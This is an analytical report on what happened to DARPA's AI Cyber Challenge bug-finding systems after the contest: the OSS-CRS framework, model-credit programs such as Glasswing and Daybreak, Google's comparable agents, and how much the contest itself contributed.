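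Each system gets its own processor cores, a memory limit and a dollar budget for language models. All requests to these models pass through one gateway, which adds up each system's costs and blocks further requests once the budget is spent. A sample configuration gives one part of Atlantis five cores, 16 GB of memory and $100. Chin and colleagues warn that a run without such controls can cost more than $1,000 an hour. The gateway also translates the model names in a system's code into a provider's names, so replacing a withdrawn model only requires editing a settings file.

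The systems cooperate by sharing files. For example, when a fuzzer from one team finds an input that crashes the program, it writes the input to its own folder, and OSS-CRS copies it to a shared folder that every system can read. A patching agent from another team reads the input and writes a patch. OSS-CRS then restores the saved snapshot, applies the patch, recompiles what has changed, and reruns the input and the project's tests. Because the systems never communicate directly, one can crash without stopping the others.

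At first, OSS-CRS removed duplicates only if two files were identical, so it kept different inputs that triggered the same flaw. In May 2026 the developers added a stage that groups related crashes, using components from Atlantis, RoboDuck and Google's fuzzing service.

### Ten bugs, then seven

Team Atlanta's members needed about three working days to port the part of Atlantis that handles several languages, more than four for the C part and one for the Java part. Engineers who hadn't built Atlantis would probably have needed much longer. The team replaced the cloud commands and the contest's reporting system but left most of the search methods unchanged, so little of what made Atlantis good at finding bugs depended on the cloud. They also dropped a few components, including concolic execution, which had contributed only 1.7% of Atlantis's results in the contest.

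Chin and colleagues tested the ported system on eight OSS-Fuzz projects, ranging from 3,000 lines of code to almost two million. They used a single computer and gave each project 16 processor cores, 24 hours and at most $50 for language models. The system found ten previously unknown bugs, three of them high-severity. At one run per project, the models cost no more than $400, or $40 a bug, not counting the computer or the work of reviewing every patch by hand. When the paper appeared, maintainers had fixed three of the bugs, confirmed one, and not yet responded about the other six.

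The test shows that most of Atlantis can work on one machine. It gives little evidence of how much Atlantis adds to the free tools, because Chin and colleagues don't report what an ordinary fuzzer would have found in the same 24 hours. It is also unclear which system wrote the patches. Chin and colleagues credit Atlantis, but the parts the team had ported find bugs and don't write patches, and the one patching system the paper lists for OSS-CRS is a new agent based on Claude Code.

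Chin, Kim and colleagues (2026) presented a later version at a USENIX security conference in August. The most obvious criticism of the first version was that it had tested the framework with only one finalist's system, and by August they had ported components from all of them. They also described "the majority" of the releases as largely unusable, instead of all seven. But the results had shrunk to seven bugs in six projects, one of them high-severity. They don't explain the change in the abstract. Maintainers may have rejected some of the reports or rated the bugs less serious than the team had.

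### A home at the foundation, but few known users

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) took in OSS-CRS in April 2026 (Diecks, 2026, *From AIxCC to OpenSSF*). OSS-CRS is a "sandbox" project there, a status that brings mentoring, regular meetings and publicity, according to Georgia Tech (2026). Georgia Tech doesn't mention money or paid engineers, and Chin told the university that a lack of long-term maintenance was one reason the contest systems had been hard to use. The foundation also hosts FuzzingBrain and has set up a special interest group for all such systems. It had accepted a third tool, which Woeste doesn't name, but the transfer wasn't complete when she wrote.

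According to OpenSSF's *Meeting Notes* (2026), the developers had integrated all the finalists' bug-finding systems by April 20. Finding and patching bugs in real software was still on the to-do list, and the group hadn't yet chosen which projects to examine. The developers had stopped working on running OSS-CRS remotely because they were waiting for an Azure account.

By July, someone in the group had searched for bugs with and without OSS-CRS, and OSS-CRS compared poorly. Security researchers often look for one kind of mistake across many projects. An ordinary AI agent can do this by checking out one project after another, but OSS-CRS examines a single project at a time. OpenSSF recorded that it couldn't apply findings from one project to the next, resume an interrupted search or choose its own targets. Two weeks later, the developers had a change under review that would let a new run start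 from the results of an old one.

The developers have also made the framework easier to use. A setup command now guides users through the model settings, and people with a Claude subscription can run two of the agents without buying separate access. In June they presented an agent that writes new harnesses, with the terminal program tmux as the example. The agent could let the systems test more of a project's code, but the project still needs OSS-Fuzz build files, which most software doesn't have.

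A few outsiders have contributed code. In July the group had pending changes from "MIT LL," presumably MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, a defense research center. That suggests people beyond the original teams are at least trying OSS-CRS. But the group's notes from April to July mention no project whose maintainers routinely run one of the systems, and neither Diecks nor Woeste names one. The bug-finding campaigns they describe were the work of the teams themselves. Some maintainers may be using the tools privately, since downloading them doesn't require registration.

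Faulty patches are another reason for maintainers to hesitate. Diecks reports that the OSS-CRS team read 630 AI-written patches and found that 20% to 40% were wrong, even though all of them had passed every automatic check. Collecting patches from several systems and selecting the one most likely to be correct did at least as well as the best single system, but the patches still needed review. OpenSSF plans to have people check findings and patches before they reach a project. This would spare maintainers a lot of work, but it would make the systems closer to a service run by specialists than a tool any project can run itself.

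Expert review misses some errors. Exame's *OpenAI acelera busca por falhas, mas correções viram gargalo da defesa* (2026) describes a Trail of Bits study, published in October, of more than 130 changes that projects had already accepted. The company found 21 regressions, or places where a change had made something worse. Sixteen affected what the software did, four affected builds or tests, and one slowed a program down. By the company's own assessment, none weakened a security protection.

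### Xint and the medical devices

Theori sells Xint to businesses that want their products checked. It told Cybersecurity Dive in May 2026 that this was going "quite successfully," but did not say how many customers it had. Paying customers give the company an incentive to keep improving the software, and there is no such incentive for the archived contest release. Theori presumably keeps its own improvements private.

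The most impressive claims for Xint come from its own team. In a 2026 Federal News Network commentary, *The AI arms race everyone’s ignoring*, the team says it reproduced flaws that Anthropic's Mythos model had found in the FreeBSD operating system and the video software FFmpeg, then found 12 more in the same code. It also says it found a critical, nine-year-old flaw in the Linux kernel in an hour. Reproducing a known flaw is easier than discovering one, so the 12 new flaws are better evidence, but the commentary doesn't identify them. The team also complains that the government doesn't require security testing before software goes into critical infrastructure, a requirement that would bring Theori customers.

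Trail of Bits decided not to sell Buttercup. Trent Brunson, its director of research and development, told Cybersecurity Dive that selling it would "fundamentally" change the company. Instead, the company works mostly on open-source packages and, with the Department of Health and Human Services, looks for flaws in medical devices. Cybersecurity Dive calls the medical-device work the biggest success so far in reaching critical infrastructure. Michael Brown, a principal security engineer at Trail of Bits, said the project had fixed many vulnerabilities by working closely with healthcare providers and their suppliers, but he gave no number.

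Trail of Bits could not use Buttercup for medical devices because Buttercup reads source code. Medical devices run on firmware, the built-in software that controls the hardware, and investigators usually have it only as compiled machine code. The company had to build an entirely new system, though the contest may still have helped by giving it experience and a reputation.

Even for ordinary software, the teams had to change their systems after the contest to produce readable reports and handle more varied inputs than the contest's carefully prepared challenges.

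### Why infrastructure operators hold back

DARPA had hoped the systems would help protect power plants, hospitals and water utilities, many of which run old and badly maintained software. It has briefed several sector coordinating councils, through which companies in an industry work with the government on security, and introduced the teams to operators. By May 2026 Theori had signed agreements with "fewer than five" of these organizations, according to Tyler Nighswander, a researcher at the company.

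Nighswander told Cybersecurity Dive that some operators don't understand how the systems would work in their environment, while others think their own security staff are enough. A third group is interested but can't get the necessary permissions, and he called this red tape the biggest limitation so far. His company had been trying to sell to these operators, and some of them may have had good reasons to refuse. An operator with highly customized equipment often can't test a patch safely, or can't install one at all, so a longer list of flaws may not help it much.

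Andrew Carney, the DARPA manager, thinks the systems' ability to test their own patches could overcome this problem, and says he spends a lot of time on it in his conversations with operators. In the contest, though, those tests required source code, build files and a harness. Hospitals rarely have any of these for the machines they buy, but the manufacturers do. That makes manufacturers the more natural users of the technology, and the medical-device project involves them for much the same reason.

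Operators can also benefit without doing anything new. Manufacturers build a lot of open-source code into their devices, so fixes to common libraries can reach operators through product updates. Carney presents the teams' open-source work as a way to help operators in this way and to start conversations with the industry.

Lower costs might eventually persuade more organizations to run the released systems. Brunson said that a company could spend $50,000 to $75,000 on a search with Claude and get little useful information, and he expects cost-conscious operators to prefer the finalists' cheaper systems. He was comparing his own field's products with a competitor's, and most of the released systems also depend on commercial models. They spend less on those models by using fixed budgets and relying more on conventional tools.

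It may also be too early to judge. Cybersecurity Dive notes that self-driving cars took years to reach the market after DARPA's first race for them in 2004. Carney is more optimistic about the bug-finding systems, and said DARPA had never expected "a technical miracle" that was also "economically feasible at the same time." But AI companies have started offering operators their own help, so the finalists may not have years to win them over. In August 2026, a year after the final, RAND's *Hardening Critical Infrastructure Software in an Era of Rapid AI Advancement* proposed meetings in cycles of four to six weeks to write practical guidance for operators who want to start using AI to assess their software. It lists Anthropic's Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak among the programs to learn from.

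### The same tools for attackers

An attacker can download the released systems as easily as a maintainer can. Chin and colleagues acknowledge this risk but argue that the benefits outweigh it because the systems produce tested patches as well as proofs, which favors defense. They also say they ran their experiments in isolated containers and withheld the details of each bug until the maintainers had acknowledged the report.

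These precautions restrict only the researchers. An attacker can run the same software, switch off the patching agents and keep the proofs. A patch also protects nobody until a project accepts it and users install it. In the researchers' test, six of the ten bugs were still waiting for a first response from the maintainers, and an attacker running the same system in those weeks could have found the same bugs. OSS-CRS may increase the risk, since the difficulty of running the original releases had kept out attackers along with everybody else.

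Other arguments for releasing the code are stronger than the one about patches. Turning a proof into a working attack takes further skill, though AI models have made that easier too. More importantly, attackers don't need these systems. Fuzzers have been free for years, and the Xint team's commentary cites a Google report from May 2026 that hackers had used an AI model to find an unknown flaw and exploit it to get around two-factor authentication. Keeping the finalists' code secret would have done little to stop such groups, and it would have left volunteer projects with nothing to run unless they paid a company like Theori.

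So the release probably gave capable attackers only a little help. The benefit to defenders has also been limited, because so few of them run the systems. For now, the benefit comes mostly from the teams searching other people's code and reporting what they find. That can still protect many users, but only as long as the teams keep doing it.

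## What donated model credits bought, and what the donors gained

The teams that still search other people's code have to pay for the language models they use. AI companies have mostly supported this work with credits instead of cash, both in DARPA's contest and in the much larger programs they started in 2026.

Credits presumably cost a donor less than their list price, as with OpenAI's grants, and unused credits cost the donor nothing, so the announced sum is the most the gift could be worth. The donor also decides how long the credits last. In Anthropic's Project Glasswing, they cover use of the company's Mythos Preview model during a trial period. After that, participants pay $25 per million tokens (pieces of words) the model reads and $125 per million it writes, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026).

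Credits tie recipients to the donor's models, and they don't pay for people to check a model's work or maintain the software later. That labor can cost much more than the model. When Zhang and colleagues tested the programming agent Claude Code on the flaws from DARPA's final, the model use cost $119.53 and checking the patches by hand took a person-week.

### Gifts and spending limits in DARPA's contest

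For the final, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each gave every team $50,000 in credits, for a total of $150,000 per team and $1.05 million across the seven teams. DARPA (2025) announced the gifts in March, three months before the scored round, and described them as support for developing the systems. The same three companies had given each team $5,000 in credits for the semifinal. Microsoft also gave semifinal credits, which DARPA later described as Azure cloud credits.

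In the scored round, each team could spend up to $50,000 on all its models combined and $85,000 on computing. The model limit is easy to confuse with the donations because a single company's gift to a team was also $50,000. DARPA doesn't say who paid for the models used in that round. If the donated credits covered them, at least $700,000 of the $1.05 million in credits remained for development; otherwise, all of it was for development.

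The table shows each team's spending in the scored round, based on Zhang and colleagues' data. The last column gives each team's total spending per accepted patch.

| Team | Computing | Models | Share of model limit used | Cost per accepted patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | $73,900 | $29,400 | 59% | $3,300 |
| Trail of Bits | $18,500 | $21,100 | 42% | $2,100 |
| Theori | $20,300 | $11,500 | 23% | $1,600 |
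| All You Need Is A Fuzzing Brain | $63,200 | $12,200 | 24% | $5,400 |
| Shellphish | $54,900 | $2,900 | 6% | $5,300 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | $38,700 | $1,100 | 2% | $13,300 |
| Lacrosse | $7,100 | $600 | 1% | $7,800 |
| All seven | $276,600 | $78,800 | 23% | $3,600 |

Carney gave slightly higher totals at DEF CON, $82,000 for models and $359,000 in all. His figures imply almost the same spending on computing, so the difference is in what was spent on models. In both sets of figures, computing made up more than three quarters of the cost.

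Together, the teams spent less than a quarter of their model budget and less than half of their computing budget. Team Atlanta came closest to a limit, spending 87% of its computing budget. The organizers had deliberately set the budgets high enough that money would not restrict what the teams tried.

The teams that spent more on models generally scored higher, with Theori and All You Need Is A Fuzzing Brain the only exceptions. The spending may not have caused the higher scores, because a system that crashes stops both scoring and spending. Lacrosse, for example, spent very little because its scheduler failed early. 42-b3yond-6ug earned the second-most points for proofs with only $1,100 of model use, and Theori earned the most points per dollar, 6.6 per $1,000 compared with Team Atlanta's 3.8.

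More credits would therefore have made little difference during the final. They may have mattered more in the months before it, when the teams repeatedly ran unfinished systems to find out what worked. A university group could have had trouble paying for that, but neither DARPA nor Zhang and colleagues report how much of the $1.05 million the teams used.

The generous limits also made the results less relevant to volunteers. Zhang and colleagues note that finalists could spend hundreds of dollars on each challenge, while a small project needs a cheap tool that runs on one machine. They suggest adding a low-budget track to future contests.

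### Where the $152 comes from

DARPA said the systems produced bug reports and patches at "an average cost per competition task of about $152." It called this a fraction of the cost of traditional methods and noted that bug bounties, which companies pay to people who report flaws, range from hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars.

Carney's slides define a task as a successful proof, patch, judgment on a static-analysis report, or bundle, but don't give the number of tasks. Zhang and colleagues list 590 submissions from the seven teams, excluding duplicates. Their accuracy rates imply that 431 of these were correct, which is consistent with the rates on Carney's slides.

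| Spending divided by | Number | Models only | Models and computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct submissions | 431 | $190 | $833 |
| All submissions, right or wrong | 590 | $139 | $608 |
| Planted flaws patched | 43 | $1,907 | $8,349 |

None of these comes to $152. If DARPA divided the full $359,000, it must have counted about 2,360 successes, more than five times the number of correct submissions. Duplicates could explain the gap, since Lacrosse alone produced more than 1,200 proofs of a single flaw, but then about half of the "tasks" would be repeats of one finding. If DARPA divided only the $82,000 for models, it counted about 540 successes. That is closer to the published numbers, and an early count might well have been off by that much, but the $152 would then leave out most of the cost of running the systems.

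The figure also leaves out the $29.5 million in prizes, the teams' two years of work and the credits they used in development. It makes sense to omit these from a running cost because they went into software that people can reuse. Dividing the prizes by the 43 patched flaws to get a price of almost $700,000 each would be just as misleading.

A more basic problem with the bug bounty comparison is that a bounty pays for a complete finding the company has accepted, while the $152 is the machine cost of a single step. A bounty also has to compensate the finder for hours spent on searches that led nowhere. One flaw could produce four successes (a proof, a patch, a judgment and a bundle), which would cost $608 at DARPA's rate, within the range of bounties DARPA quotes. The organizers also supplied the harnesses and build instructions, which a bounty hunter may have to work out alone.

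The cost per accepted patch is a better guide for someone thinking of running one of these systems. It was $1,600 to $3,300 for the three prizewinners, which could still be a good price for a correct repair to important software. A maintainer would also have to count the time spent checking the repair.

### What the AIxCC donors received

Some of the benefits to the donors are on record. DARPA thanked the companies by name in its announcements, and Carney's presentation on the award stage listed the three models each team had used most. OpenAI's models filled 13 of the 21 places on those lists, Anthropic's filled eight, and Google's filled none.

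The order by spending is different. The teams spent about $55,000 on Anthropic's models, or 69% of the model money, and about $20,000 on OpenAI's, together 94% of the total. Google had given as much as the other two, but the teams spent less than $5,000 on its models in the scored round. Carney's lists probably count requests instead of dollars, because the three models listed for Team Atlanta were all OpenAI's, even though the team spent three times as much on Anthropic's.

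The donors also gained two years of skilled teams building software around commercial models. Zhang and colleagues say the contest did little to explore open models, which users can run and modify themselves. Two teams trained open models further, but only one used the result in the final. The researchers blame the cost and uncertainty of training, and the lack of incentive in the contest. Free credits must have strengthened the teams' preference for commercial models, though they might have chosen them anyway because they were better.

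What the companies learned is less clear. The contest produced detailed evidence of where models succeed and fail at security work, but Zhang and colleagues published their analysis, so competitors can read it too. The donors also gave the teams technical support and may have heard about problems that way. DARPA doesn't mention any private access to the teams' data in its announcements.

The donors' motives can only be inferred. The companies may have wanted future customers, recruits or a good relationship with a defense agency, and they may also have wanted the software they depend on to be safer. The gifts were cheap enough that any one of these reasons would have justified them. At list price, the seven teams' total model bill for the scored round was less than a quarter of what one donor had pledged.

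### Credits for models that few can use

The finalists used models that were on general sale. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began to restrict who could use their strongest models for security work, so their support now includes access to those models as well as credits. This gives them a kind of influence the AIxCC donors didn't have. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organizations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview.

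| Program | Support promised | Who can take part | Restrictions | Published results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Glasswing (Anthropic, April 2026) | Up to $100 million in credits and $4 million in cash | About 50 organizations at first, then about 200 | Partners must meet security criteria | Counts of flaws found, reported and patched |
| Trusted Access for Cyber (OpenAI, February 2026) | $10 million in credits, through the existing grant program | Security staff whom OpenAI has vetted | No data theft, malware or unauthorized testing | None in the two main announcements |
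| Daybreak (OpenAI, May 2026) | $1 billion in subsidized access and support | Vetted defenders, with subsidies mainly for those short of money | Extra checks for sensitive capabilities | Merged open-source patches, and flaws found by OpenAI's own engineers |

Glasswing's launch partners include Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and JPMorganChase, which could easily pay for their own model use, so early access is more valuable to them than the discount from the credits. The public may still benefit, because flaws in these companies' products affect billions of people. Anthropic gave the $4 million in cash, less than 4% of the package, to the Apache Software Foundation and two groups that help open-source projects with security. The money was meant to help maintainers respond to what the models were finding.

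Anthropic says it restricts the model because no AI company has safeguards that reliably prevent misuse. Tolomia (2026) reports in *Anthropic is expanding its restricted cybersecurity AI program to roughly 200 partners* that organizations joining in June had to meet the company's security criteria. Such rules make sense for a model that can write working attacks, but a volunteer project is less likely than a bank to meet them. Open-source maintainers can, however, apply for access through a separate Anthropic program.

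### What Glasswing has reported

Anthropic had promised public results within 90 days and published them after 45. According to its May 2026 update, also titled *Project Glasswing*, the company and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of internet traffic, found 2,000 bugs in its own systems and rated 400 as serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. At one unnamed bank, the model helped stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million. Claims of prevented harm like this are rare, and only Anthropic has reported this one.

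Open-source projects repaired their flaws much more slowly than Anthropic's business customers did. By late May, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to open-source maintainers, who had patched 75. Some maintainers asked the company to send fewer reports because they needed more time. Business customers had used another Claude model to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. Anthropic explains that these customers were repairing their own code, while open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers and a longer disclosure process.

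By November 2, Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws of all severities in 680 projects and knew of 629 patches (Anthropic, 2026). That is 12%, about twice the share in the spring, but more than 4,400 reported flaws still had no known patch.

Outsiders have had trouble confirming such numbers. In September, VulnCheck researcher Garrity (2026) reported in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* that he found only 202 fixed flaws in Anthropic's public ledger when its dashboard showed 421. The ledger also listed 245 findings that Anthropic had withdrawn. Of the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% as serious, while the maintainers rated 51.3% as serious. Garrity's employer sells vulnerability data, so it has an interest in the subject, but he took his figures from Anthropic's own records.

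Part of the mismatch may be innocent. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* says that the dashboard lists a flaw's public identifiers only after the disclosure period ends, so some patched flaws may not yet appear in full. The dashboard also counts a flaw as patched if a fix arrives after the report, and the maintainers may have learned of some of those flaws from somebody else.

The security writer Bruce Schneier is harsher, calling the program "a fantastic PR move" in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* and complaining that the company expects people to trust claims it won't document. Anthropic has a sound reason to withhold details of unpatched flaws, but it got the publicity immediately, while outsiders have to wait months for evidence they can check.

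### From free trial to paid service

In August, Anthropic announced another $35 million for open-source security, all of it in credits. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) says the credits will support organizations that patch flaws in widely used projects, automate that work in ways others can copy, or try to make software resistant to whole classes of attack. The company planned to begin with a few large grants and name the recipients later.

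On the same day, Anthropic let business customers pay to scan their code with Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview. They receive a list of flaws and suggested patches but can't give the model instructions directly. This lets many more defenders benefit from the model without giving them a tool for writing attacks, and it gives Anthropic a product to sell.

In October, Anthropic began moving Glasswing's members into its Cyber Verification Program, which has three levels of access. According to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), it is open to customers with a paid plan, a billing account or access through a cloud provider, but not to users of the free plan. The subsidized trial that began in April thus became part of the company's commercial service within six months. That may be the only way to keep it going, since a company can't give away model use forever. But organizations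 that built their security work around the free credits may now have to find money for it.

### Trusted Access and Daybreak

OpenAI's safeguards sometimes block defenders' legitimate work. Through Trusted Access for Cyber, the company checks users' identities and then relaxes some of those safeguards. Teams that need even more permissive models can ask to join an invitation-only group.

In April, OpenAI named 17 companies that had signed up. Eight are banks or investment firms, including Goldman Sachs and Citi, and most of the others are large technology or security companies. OpenAI listed the four organizations that received credits separately, so as far as the announcement shows, most of the named participants got access but no financial help. OpenAI said it wanted, in return, to learn from real-world use and improve its safety systems. The AIxCC donors may have benefited in the same way,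 but that is only a guess.

TechRadar's *OpenAI puts its money where its mouth is* reports that Daybreak, which OpenAI launched in May, has two levels, Blue and Red. SiliconANGLE reports that OpenAI planned to require physical security keys for logging in and to watch for unauthorized activity. It also reports that OpenAI's engineers used one of the program's models to find two serious flaws in Chrome, which Google has patched. Those engineers work for the company that makes the model, so their success is weak evidence of what a small utility could do with it.

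The program's open-source project, Patch the Planet, comes closer to providing the expert review that credits lack, because Trail of Bits' engineers check the findings. Engadget's *OpenAI's new Daybreak initiative will help open-source projects fend off bugs* quotes the firm's warning that the models can produce "a firehose of security findings."

The $1 billion that OpenAI promised in September is almost a thousand times as much as the three companies gave the AIxCC finalists. OpenAI gives priority to water utilities, community banks, electricity providers, local governments, nonprofits and open-source maintainers. These organizations are much better candidates for aid than Apple or Goldman Sachs, but they are also the least likely to have staff who can act on the results.

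Seven expert teams, running automated systems day and night for almost six days, spent only $82,000 on models. Without outside help, a water utility with one IT employee could hardly use a large credit balance within the six months OpenAI intends. Mboizi (2026) reports in *OpenAI Commits $1B to Put Daybreak AI in Defenders’ Hands* that defenders can also use Daybreak through participating security vendors, which might provide some of that help. How the $1 billion is divided between people and model use will therefore matter more than the total.

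Organizations have to apply, and applying guarantees neither funding nor access, according to OpenAI's *Apply for Daybreak access credits*. OpenAI has also been holding meetings for utilities, and the second drew participants from 40 states and the District of Columbia. Help Net Security points out that this figure measures meeting attendance.

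## Whether the tools would have come without the programs

A sponsor deserves credit only for the difference its program made. Without the program, a tool might have come later, stayed closed to outsiders, or never existed. Nobody can observe 2023 to 2025 without the programs, so the evidence has to come from what others were building in those years and what the participants would probably have done anyway. There is plenty of this evidence for DARPA's contest, because the AI companies that donated credits were also building their own systems.

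### What the AI companies built for themselves

According to Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026), the company's Chrome security team was already using language models to improve fuzzing in 2023, the year DARPA announced AIxCC. In 2024 the team worked with Project Zero, Google's vulnerability research group, on Naptime, which gave a language model specialized tools for finding flaws. Big Sleep, an agent developed from Naptime, appeared in November 2024, nine months before DARPA announced the AIxCC winners.

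Google credits its Big Sleep agent with stopping an attack. Google Cloud reports that the agent and Google's threat analysts identified a critical SQLite flaw that only attackers knew about and were about to use, and that Google blocked the attempt before it happened. Only Google has reported this, but the finalists haven't claimed that their systems prevented any harm. According to iTnews' *Google publishes 20 new vulnerabilities found by its Big Sleep AI*, Google also published a first batch of 20 flaws that Big Sleep had found in open-source software, including Redis, in August 2025.

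Google's repair agent, CodeMender, followed in October 2025. *Introducing CodeMender* (Popa and Flynn, 2025) says that open-source projects had already accepted 72 of the agent's fixes, twice as many as the FuzzingBrain team reported four months later. Human researchers reviewed every patch before submitting it. Google had by then been building CodeMender for six months, so the work began before DARPA's final.

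Since July 2026 Google has combined CodeMender with OSS-Fuzz. When the free service finds a memory error in an enrolled C or C++ project, it can now attach a tested patch to the report. Google's engineers review the patches during the trial phase, and the service sends none to projects that restrict AI-written code (Kilian and Ingram, *From Finding to Fixing*, 2026). The combined service is very close to what DARPA wanted, and Google built it with its own agent instead of a finalist's. Kilian and Ingram don't report how many patches maintainers have accepted, but the service is open to far more projects than are known to run any of the finalists' systems.

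Google is more restrictive with the agent itself, CodeMender. Cloud customers got a preview in July (Help Net Security, *Google gives developers an AI bug hunter that also writes patches*, 2026), and the agent was still in preview in November (Pogorelec, *Google puts new limits on AI agents that hunt threats*, 2026). Only a few governments and trusted partners can use the version with Google's specialized security model. In tests on V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript, that model found 55 confirmed issues, including 10 that Claude Opus 4.6 and Google's general model both missed (Help Net Security, *Google’s Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber becomes a vulnerability hunter*, 2026).

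Google's own products benefit most directly. Big Sleep and CodeMender check changes to Chrome every day, and in May 2026 they kept more than 20 vulnerabilities out of the released browser. Chrome's developers fixed 1,072 security bugs in two recent versions, more than in the previous 23 combined, but that number includes bugs reported by all sources, not just these tools.

OpenAI introduced a similar agent, Aardvark, in October 2025 and later renamed it Codex Security. Anthropic gave selected partners Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. By November, Anthropic knew of 629 patches for the flaws it had reported to open-source projects.

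Smaller companies were building such systems too. On January 27, 2026, the developers of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, announced twelve previously unknown vulnerabilities. The company AISLE says its AI system discovered all twelve, and Schneier (2026) quotes its post with approval in *AI Found Twelve New Vulnerabilities in OpenSSL*. DARPA's finalists had searched OpenSSL for real flaws only months earlier, and Woeste doesn't name it among the projects with findings from the final. The comparison is unfair to the finalists, who worked against a deadline and scored only for crashes, but AISLE evidently didn't need the contest to build a capable system.

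### Traces of the contest in Google's work

These dates make it unlikely that the AI companies needed DARPA to give them the idea. The contest may still have influenced what they did with it, and there is direct evidence of this in one case. When Google's researchers announced Big Sleep's first SQLite flaw in November 2024, they wrote that a bug Team Atlanta found in SQLite during DARPA's semifinal had inspired them to test their agent there too. The contest therefore influenced Google's choice of target, but Naptime, the basis of the agent, already existed.

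The evidence that the contest influenced CodeMender is weaker. Like several finalists' systems, CodeMender combines language models with fuzzing, conventional code analysis and a second model that critiques each patch. Google may have learned from the semifinal, or its engineers may have arrived at a similar design independently because they had the same problem and similar models. Popa and Flynn mention Big Sleep and OSS-Fuzz as earlier work, but not the contest.

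DARPA might also claim credit for turning attention from finding flaws to repairing them, but any company with a successful bug-finder would have run into the need for repairs. Carney, the contest's manager, says in DARPA's *AIxCC* (2025), a podcast episode, that he saw many efforts to automate discovery and wanted to fill the gap in patching. The Record's *AI Cyber Challenge winners at DEF CON 2025* quotes him calling quality patching "a crucial accomplishment." Google also started with finding flaws, using Big Sleep, and turned to repairing them with CodeMender a year later. Popa and Flynn give a simpler reason for that move: AI was finding flaws faster than people could fix them.

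### Ordinary coding agents, half a year later

A test from early 2026 helps show how long the finalists' lead in patching lasted. Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026) reports how general-purpose programming agents did on 63 crashes from DARPA's final. The team tried ten combinations of four agent programs (Claude Code, Codex CLI, Gemini CLI and Copilot) and five models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

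Each agent received the source code, the build tools, an input that crashed the program and the crash report. It ran with its default settings and got no advice about security. After each attempt, an automatic check compiled the patched program, ran the project's tests and tried the crashing input. If anything failed, the agent received the error and could try again, with a limit of three attempts. Team members then reviewed the patches manually.

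| Agent | Flaws correctly repaired, of 63 | Share of passing patches that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 2025 | 33 (52%) | 62% |
| Weakest combination, 2026 | About 36 (57%) | About 60% |
| Best combination, 2026 | About 45 (71%) | About 80% |

The table may understate the improvement. Team Atlanta calls the 2025 result a direct baseline, but Zhang and colleagues combined three runs to get it, while the 2026 agents ran only once. However, the newer models could have learned about some of these flaws in training, which could make the improvement look larger than it is. The model in the 2025 test finished its training before the final's challenges existed.

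The best agent repaired slightly more flaws than the 43 that all seven finalists had patched between them, though the finalists also had to find the flaws first. For someone who already has a crashing input, a standard programming agent now does about as well as all the finalists together did in 2025. At least nine of its repairs must be for flaws that neither of the general agents in the 2025 experiment could fix.

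The choice of model mattered more than the choice of agent program. Replacing Claude Opus 4.5 with Opus 4.6 brought a clear improvement, while running the same model in a different program usually changed the total by only a few patches. AI companies were improving their models for many reasons unrelated to DARPA, so most of this progress would have come without the contest. As models improved, a team that had spent two years building patching agents around the models of 2024 and 2025 lost much of its advantage within months.

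Purpose-built systems may still be better at the difficult repairs. Some general agents made a block of memory larger instead of correcting the calculation that overran it. For a flaw in the Java logging library Log4j, many agents allowed remote lookups through a list of approved protocols, when the right repair was to turn the lookups off.

*Prism* (2026) describes a specialized patching system from KAIST, a South Korean university whose researchers took part in Team Atlanta. Prism fixed 77 of 92 vulnerabilities from the contest (84%), at least 27 percentage points more than any system its developers compared it with. In the 21 cases where the crash report didn't show where the repair belonged, Prism fixed 13 (62%) and the best alternative fixed about 38%. Prism's developers chose the comparisons, and the 92 vulnerabilities are a different set from the 63, so the results don't show that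 Prism would beat the best agents of 2026.

Zhang and colleagues expect stronger models to simplify future systems but not replace conventional tools, because models still report flaws that don't exist and give different answers from one run to the next. They have built such systems, so they have an interest in that conclusion, but Google's practice supports it. Its Chrome team still finds fuzzing especially effective for bugs that involve distant parts of the program.

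### What probably needed the contest

DARPA can most credibly take credit for the open code. The companies' systems are closed, and they decide who may use them and at what price. All seven finalists had to publish their systems' code to receive their prize money. That requirement probably mattered most for Theori, which now sells its technology and would have had little reason to give an early version away. It may have changed less at Trail of Bits, which says it strongly believes in open source, and at the universities, which often publish their software anyway.

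Few outsiders run the finalists' open code, so its main value for now may be as a fallback. A volunteer project that gets free patches from Google depends on Google continuing to supply them. If Google stopped, other developers could start from the finalists' code.

The contest also left a public set of flaws with known answers, which both Team Atlanta and the developers of Prism used. Without it, researchers would still have had other tests, such as CyberGym, a collection of past flaws from OSS-Fuzz on which Google evaluated its security model. But most of the flaws in DARPA's set were new to the models of 2025, an advantage that will fade as companies train new models on text about the contest.

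Some later work clearly depends on the prize money. Team Atlanta promised $2 million, half of its final prize, to its laboratory at Georgia Tech. It says the money will pay for research, scholarships and running Atlantis on open-source projects, and that OpenAI has added a donation and model credits. DARPA's bonus program also paid directly for the search that found 83 vulnerabilities. Other tools might have found some of those flaws eventually, but attackers would have had longer to exploit them.

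The participants' accounts are less conclusive. Kathleen Fisher, who directs the DARPA office responsible for the contest, says in the DARPA podcast that many of them began as skeptics, expecting conventional program analysis to win. Tyler Nighswander of Theori describes "a massive shift in what I think is possible," and says the team was surprised when its system found real bugs as well as planted ones. So the contest probably persuaded some very skilled people to take language models seriously sooner, though better models would presumably have persuaded them within a year or two.

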